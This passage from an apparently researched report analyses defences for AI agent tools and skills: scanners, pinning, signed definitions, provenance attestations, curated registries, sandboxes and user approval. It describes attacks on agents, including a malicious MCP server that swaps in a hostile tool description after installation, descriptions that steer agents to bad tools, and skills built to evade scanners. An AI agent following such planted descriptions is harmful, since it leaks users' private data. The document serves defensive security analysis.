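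An attacker who can run a scanner can keep changing a skill until it passes before publishing it, while the defender has to decide in advance what to look for. Cost also favours the attacker, because a registry that scans tens of thousands of skills has reason to use cheaper models and limit how much of each skill they process.

Trail of Bits also found that Anthropic's official skills for Office documents include a legitimate script that looks malicious. It makes another program load extra code, a technique that malware also uses, probably because it needs to do so to work inside Anthropic's restricted environment. Cisco's scanner gave the script only low and medium warnings, partly because the scanner's language model relied on the explanation in the skill. Those ratings were right in this case, but a malicious publisher may also be able to get lower ratings by including a false explanation.

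Trail of Bits tested skill scanners with four skills that experts wrote to get past particular scanners. The test shows that a capable attacker can expect to get through, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary malicious skills those scanners stop. The conclusion that scanners "don't work" therefore goes further than the test supports, and *MalSkills* did find 400 real malicious skills. Trail of Bits recommends curated collections instead of scanners, including its own, though it has also contributed improvements to Cisco's scanner.

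### What a pass can mean

Most skills that pass a scan are harmless, but most were harmless before the scan too. The useful question is how much a pass lowers the risk. Let p be the share of skills that are malicious, s the share of those that the scanner catches, and f the share of honest skills that it wrongly flags. The chance that a skill is malicious after it passes is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

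In *MalSkillBench*, Cisco's static scanner caught 36% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 10% of honest ones. If 0.3% of all skills are malicious, passing this scan lowers the chance that a skill is malicious only to about 0.2%. The full version of Sentry Skill Scanner caught 98.4% of malicious skills in the same benchmark, so passing its scan would lower the chance to less than 0.01%. However, it also wrongly flagged about 23% of honest skills, which a registry would reject if it blocked everything the scanner flagged.

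Both estimates assume attackers like those in the benchmark. A skill that an attacker has already tested against the scanner will pass either way, so scanning protects better against known malware and careless attackers than against patient ones.

A pass also covers only the files that the scanner read, on the day it read them. AIR's test skill passed before AIR changed the web page that the skill linked to. In late November, skills.sh still showed three passed audits for a copy of the fake ponytail skill from the TrojanPony campaign. To make these results easier to judge, Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries show which version was checked, when, and whether by a person or a program. Visitors to ClawHub could rarely rely on other users' opinions instead, since 78% of its listings in June had no stars or comments.

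## Pinning, proof of origin and limited permissions

A malicious tool can pass every scan, so some defences don't depend on recognising it. Pinning keeps a tool as it was when someone approved it. Proof of origin shows who published a tool and where they built it. Limited permissions reduce the harm any tool can do, including an undetected malicious one.

### What to pin

To pin a tool, the user or client records the version number or a hash of the contents that someone approved, and refuses anything different until someone approves the change. A pin can cover four things, but pinning one does not detect changes made elsewhere.

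| What the pin fixes | Who has to act | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of a local tool | The user | Later releases | New versions of the packages inside the tool |
| Full set of dependencies | The tool's developer, who supplies a lock file, and the launcher, which must use it | Changes to any installed package | Code or instructions that the tool fetches while running |
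| Tool definition | The client's developer | Rewritten names, descriptions and parameters | New code behind the same definition |
| Remote host | The client's developer | A move to another host | New code, or a new owner, at the same address |

*Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol specification, includes no field for a version or signature in a tool's definition. A server should send a notice when its tools change, but only to subscribed clients, and a hostile server can withhold it. To pin definitions, a client therefore has to save a hash of each one and compare it with every new list.

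Two rules in the specification make this comparison easier. Servers should list their tools in the same order each time, and they must not vary the list between connections, except to reflect the permissions sent with a request. If a reviewer and a user with the same permissions see different tools at the same moment, something is wrong.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes an attack that this comparison would catch. In a demonstration by Invariant Labs, a malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. The new instruction led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted server.

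Kraishan recommends that clients save each server's host and package hashes on first use and warn the user if either changes. He also wants registries to store every version of a server's tool definitions and to require fresh consent when a server moves to a new host. Saving hashes on first use doesn't help if the server is already malicious.

### Pins, updates and delays

Pinned software misses security fixes, as Corelight found with its frozen server, so someone has to keep checking it. Developers can make pinning easier. Corelight notified the people responsible for the 23 servers whose recommended installation pulled in new packages. Help Net Security reports that one vendor is now completely repackaging its server, and that a company hosting an exchange for AI agents now checks submissions for the problem.

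A user who doesn't want to review every update could accept new releases only after a delay. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) describes an attack on @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, an npm package with about 671,000 downloads a month. An attacker published ten malicious versions on August 28, 2026. The first public warning came 18 minutes after the first malicious version, and all ten were gone from npm in a little over three hours.

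Projects that had pinned the last clean version were safe, while those that accepted any compatible version could have installed a malicious one. Waiting a day before installing new releases would have protected those projects too. It would also have kept out the LiteLLM backdoor and the tampered Claude Code extension, which were each live for less than a day. But it would also delay urgent security fixes by a day, and it wouldn't help against a malicious change that nobody notices for weeks.

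### Signed tool definitions

Comparing hashes shows that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding signatures. Their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface is an extension to MCP that both publishers and client makers would have to adopt. It works as follows:

1. The publisher creates a private key for signing and a public key that clients use to check signatures.
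2. The publisher signs the whole definition, including the tool's name, description, parameters, version and required permissions.
3. The client checks the signature before it shows the tool to the user or the model. It can hide or block a tool whose signature is missing or wrong, or show a warning.
4. The user approves the tool, and the client saves its version, permissions and a hash of the definition.
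5. If the version or the hash later changes, the client asks for approval again.

An impostor can copy a legitimate tool's description word for word but can't sign it with the publisher's private key. To check the signature, the client needs the right public key. Bhatt and colleagues suggest supplying keys with the client or through a trusted key registry, in which case users would have to trust whoever runs the registry.

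The signature covers a tool's definition but not the code that runs, so it can miss a rug pull. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, a tool called Daily Wallpaper starts searching the user's documents for financial information, and its publisher keeps the old version number to avoid a new approval. If the publisher also leaves the definition unchanged, the signature stays valid and the client doesn't detect the change. Bhatt and colleagues would let publishers include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of its inputs and outputs, but a tool can start stealing files without changing that contract.

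The published procedure has two other weak points. A publisher is supposed to issue a new version for every change, but if the content changes without a new version number, the client only asks the user to approve it again. The procedure also leaves it to local policy whether a client accepts a version older than the one the user approved, which an attacker might use to bring back a version with a known flaw.

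Bhatt and colleagues published a modified version of MCP's Python development kit to show that the design is feasible. They argue that the design stops attacks, but they report no trials against attackers, no measurements of delay and no test of whether users understand the approval requests. The specification released in July 2026, 13 months after their paper, did not adopt signed definitions.

### What a provenance attestation proves

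A provenance attestation is a signed record of where and how a publisher built a release. It identifies the source repository, commit and branch. On npm, projects that use Trusted Publishing get one automatically.

To use this feature, a maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which workflow, or automated release process, may publish the package. When the workflow runs, according to Help Net Security, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. Maintainers therefore no longer need a long-lived publishing password that a thief could steal. Someone who builds a package on their own computer can't produce an attestation that names the publisher's repository, so a client that requires this attestation would reject the package.

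In 2026, three cases showed how a malicious release can still carry a valid attestation.

The first was a flaw that Bloom Security found in npm. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number, but npm identified approved repositories only by name. As in redirection hijacking, a stranger could register a repository name that a maintainer had given up and publish new versions of the package. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, and carried out the attack on a package of its own. It is unknown whether any real attacker did the same.

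GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed the report in June and announced a fix on October 2. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours if the maintainer hasn't used it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say whether it had also tied older configurations in this way. Bloom says npm's connection to GitLab has the same weakness.

The second case was the Miasma attack on Red Hat. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reports that an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish the backdoored packages on June 1. Changes to the main branch needed a review, so the attacker published from temporary branches, one of which existed for about a second. npm accepted the releases because it checked the repository and the name of the workflow file but not the branch. Boost published its analysis before the investigation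 had ended and inferred Red Hat's npm settings from what npm accepted.

In the third case, SafeDep found that a flaw in the @7nohe package's release workflow let a stranger run code inside it without stealing a password. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* reports that the malicious release carried valid provenance.

| Case | What the attestation recorded | What could have exposed the attack |
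|---|---|---|
| Bloom's test | A stranger's repository under the maintainer's old name | The repository's permanent number |
| Red Hat | The right repository and a temporary branch | The branch |
| @7nohe package | The right repository, and probably the main branch | The code |

In Bloom's case, a user who compared the attestation with the project's current address would have seen a difference, but one who knew only the old address might have missed it. In the @7nohe case, even a careful user would probably have found nothing wrong with the attestation, because the project's real workflow had published the malicious code.

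An attestation is evidence of where a package came from, but not of whether its publisher had good intentions. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have built the malicious version in public and given it a valid attestation. An attestation for a public package also does not show what a remote server is running.

Boost Security recommends that installers check the branch as well as the repository, and that npm let maintainers restrict releases to one branch. npm already offers staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. Boost thinks this would have stopped the Red Hat attack, but each project has to turn it on.

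The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry checks a different kind of origin, requiring publishers to prove that they control the GitHub account or web domain they publish under. This prevents a stranger from publishing under a company's domain, but not under a similar one. Someone who bought the domain after the company let it expire could presumably pass the check too.

### Curated lists

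The official MCP registry is not a curated list, where somebody reviews each tool before users can install it. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they keep servers with security flaws. When they remove a server, its metadata stays available with the status "deleted", and the operators of other listings can choose whether to drop it.

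The registry's definition of spam covers some crude attempts to get agents to choose a tool, such as submitting one server under several names or attaching marketing copy to unrelated code. ToolFlood's varied entries and TSA's natural-sounding descriptions would be harder to remove under these rules.

Some lists of servers are stricter. Anthropic may refuse to list a server in its MCP directory, or remove one, for any reason, and publishers must investigate reports of security flaws. The NSA suggests that organisations keep an internal registry of the servers they use. If a company approves only one mail tool, a rival publisher can't get the company's agent to choose its tool by writing a better description.

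A curated list fails if the reviewer misses something or the tool changes after the review. Attackers can also get into the list, as when Cursor's marketplace served the tampered Claude Code extension.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits the files, network connections and programs that a local tool can access while it runs. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients start local servers with minimal access and let users grant more, such as access to one folder. The NSA advises organisations to use the isolation features built into operating systems, such as AppContainers on Windows.

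A sandbox should prevent many of the 13 harmful behaviours in Hu and colleagues' list. Four of them, such as sending files to the attacker or downloading a program, need a network connection, so a sandbox without network access should block them. Keeping the tool out of the user's folders should also stop it from finding saved passwords or encrypting files.

Real tools often need some of this access, though. A search tool needs the internet, and a tool that tidies up files must be able to delete them. A sandbox on the user's machine also can't control what a remote tool does with the data it receives, and it can't stop any tool from returning a false answer.

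### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A tool's credentials should give it only the access it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Under Model Context Protocol guidance, servers should start with low-risk permissions and request more when the user first attempts something that requires them. The service that holds the data checks the credential on every request, so a calendar tool with read-only access can't delete an appointment or open the user's email, even if its code sends a request to do so.

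The July 2026 release of the specification also ties a client's credentials to the authorisation service that issued them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This makes it harder for a hostile service to obtain or reuse credentials meant for another service.

Narrow credentials don't help when the harmful act needs the same permission as the legitimate one. A mail tool must be able to send mail, so it can also add its publisher as a hidden recipient. Short-lived credentials help only if the attacker can't get new ones. In the Red Hat attack, each publishing credential lasted minutes, but the attacker was active on the maintainer's account for about nine and a half hours and could keep requesting new credentials.

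### Limits on outgoing traffic

To prevent data leaks, the NSA recommends routing agents' traffic through a filter that allows connections only to approved addresses. Under the new specification, remote requests carry the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can block a particular tool without reading the whole message. The gateway should also check the server's address, because two servers can use the same tool name.

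The filter would stop a weather tool from sending files to an unknown server, but it wouldn't catch the hidden recipient, because the copy leaves through the approved mail service. Approved addresses can also become unsafe, as the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce showed. The Red Hat attacker also planted a program in project folders that could unpack and run its contents offline, so the filter wouldn't stop it from starting.

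### Approval by the user

Approval is most useful when the user can see what will happen. The best-practice rules require a client to show the exact command in full and get the user's consent before it installs a local server with one click. The specification says that clients should also show a tool call's arguments before sending them, so a user could notice a bank statement in a weather request. However, the arguments don't show what the tool's code will do with them, and people who see too many approval requests stop reading them.

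The new specification also lets a server ask the user a question during a call. This can be used to confirm a deletion, but a malicious server can use it to ask for private information. Such questions therefore cannot replace an approval window that the client controls.

A client could ask for approval less often by considering the whole session. A Model Context Protocol blog post quotes a reader's suggestion that once an agent has read untrusted text, the client should block any action that could send data out, or require approval for it. To do this, the client needs reliable labels for what each tool can do. A proposal for standard trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft in April 2026, according to Model Context Protocol.

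Bhatt and colleagues propose a more detailed version, in which a policy engine checks each call against written rules about the tool, the data and the situation. Their design can also forbid certain tools from calling others. In most agents, however, the model makes every call, so a record of which tool called which may not show that one tool's description prompted the model to use another. Bhatt and colleagues also warn that the checks add delay and that complex policies are hard to write and maintain.

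The amount of useful work such limits block depends on their design. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, far more long tasks succeeded under a spending limit that rose with verified progress than under a fixed one.

### Who should do the checking

MCP's maintainers leave much of the security work to others. They write in their documentation, which the NSA quotes, that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". They run a registry but rely on package registries such as npm, and on stricter downstream listings, for closer moderation. The malicious Red Hat and @7nohe releases passed npm's publishing checks, so relying on npm does not keep out every malicious release.

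The maintainers are right that a protocol rule can't force a hostile server to behave, but they could still add standard fields for versions and signatures that every client could check. The NSA similarly complains that MCP's security depends too much on how carefully each developer implements it.

Kraishan and Boost Security want registries to do more. A registry can see when a package changes owner or a server changes host, which an ordinary user can't, and it can protect everyone at once by changing a default. Boost notes that the branch restriction and staged publishing are optional, so most projects will probably never turn them on.

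Client makers can best see what the model reads and does. According to a Model Context Protocol proposal, the specification didn't address one-click installation, which could run commands without the user's knowledge. Under the consent rule, clients must now get the user's consent first. They could reasonably compare tool definitions too, since they already receive every new list of tools.

Governments have mostly directed their guidance at organisations that use agents. On May 1, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released guidance on adopting agents carefully. TechInformed reports that the guidance brings agents into procurement and supply-chain reviews. The same article cites a survey in which 82% of enterprises had AI agents they hadn't known about. A security company commissioned the survey, but if the figure is even roughly right, many organisations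 can't review all the tools their agents use.

Whoever has the information for a check should do it. A registry can verify owners and record changes, and a client can compare definitions and restrict tools by default. Only the user or the user's employer knows which data is sensitive, so that decision has to stay with them, but users shouldn't be asked to judge code they can't see.

### Each threat against each defence

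In this table, pinning covers the full set of dependencies, tool definitions and hosts, and proof of origin includes signed definitions. The first five rows concern which tool the agent installs or calls, and the others concern what happens afterwards.

| Threat | Pinning | Proof of origin | Curated list | Sandbox | Narrow credentials | Outgoing limits | User approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
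| Flooding and persuasive descriptions | No effect | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces |
| Lookalike tools and publishers | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces |
| Package names that models invent | No effect | No effect | Stops | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces |
| Same tool name on two servers | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
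| Text that steers the agent to a bad tool | No effect | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces |
| Local tool that its publisher turns malicious | Stops | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect |
| Local tool that a hijacker turns malicious | Stops | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect |
| Remote tool that turns malicious | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
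| Local tool with harmful code from the start | No effect | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect |
| Private data or altered values in a call | No effect | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | Reduces |
| False results | No effect | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Padded results and repeated calls | No effect | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces |
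| Description that changes the use of another tool | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Honest tools that leak data together | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Honest tool with careless or outdated code | Can worsen | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | No effect |

Pinning stops a malicious update only until someone accepts it, and only if the tool doesn't load new code or instructions while running. For a remote tool, pinning detects a new description or host but not new code at the same address. It can also make accidental flaws more dangerous by keeping the old version in use after the publisher has fixed them.

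Proof of origin doesn't protect against invented package names because they have no rightful publisher to check against. An attacker who registers such a name can get a valid attestation for it. A curated list blocks these packages if the agent can install only what is on it. The list doesn't prevent benign tools from leaking data when used together, since each tool can pass review on its own.

A sandbox can help even when the attack works through a tool's arguments. In the GRAFT example, it could keep the file-reading tool out of the folder that holds the user's login key. Limits on outgoing traffic don't help when the agent puts private data in a call to a remote tool, because the tool's address is already on the approved list. They can help if a remote tool moves to a new host, because they would block that host until someone approved it.
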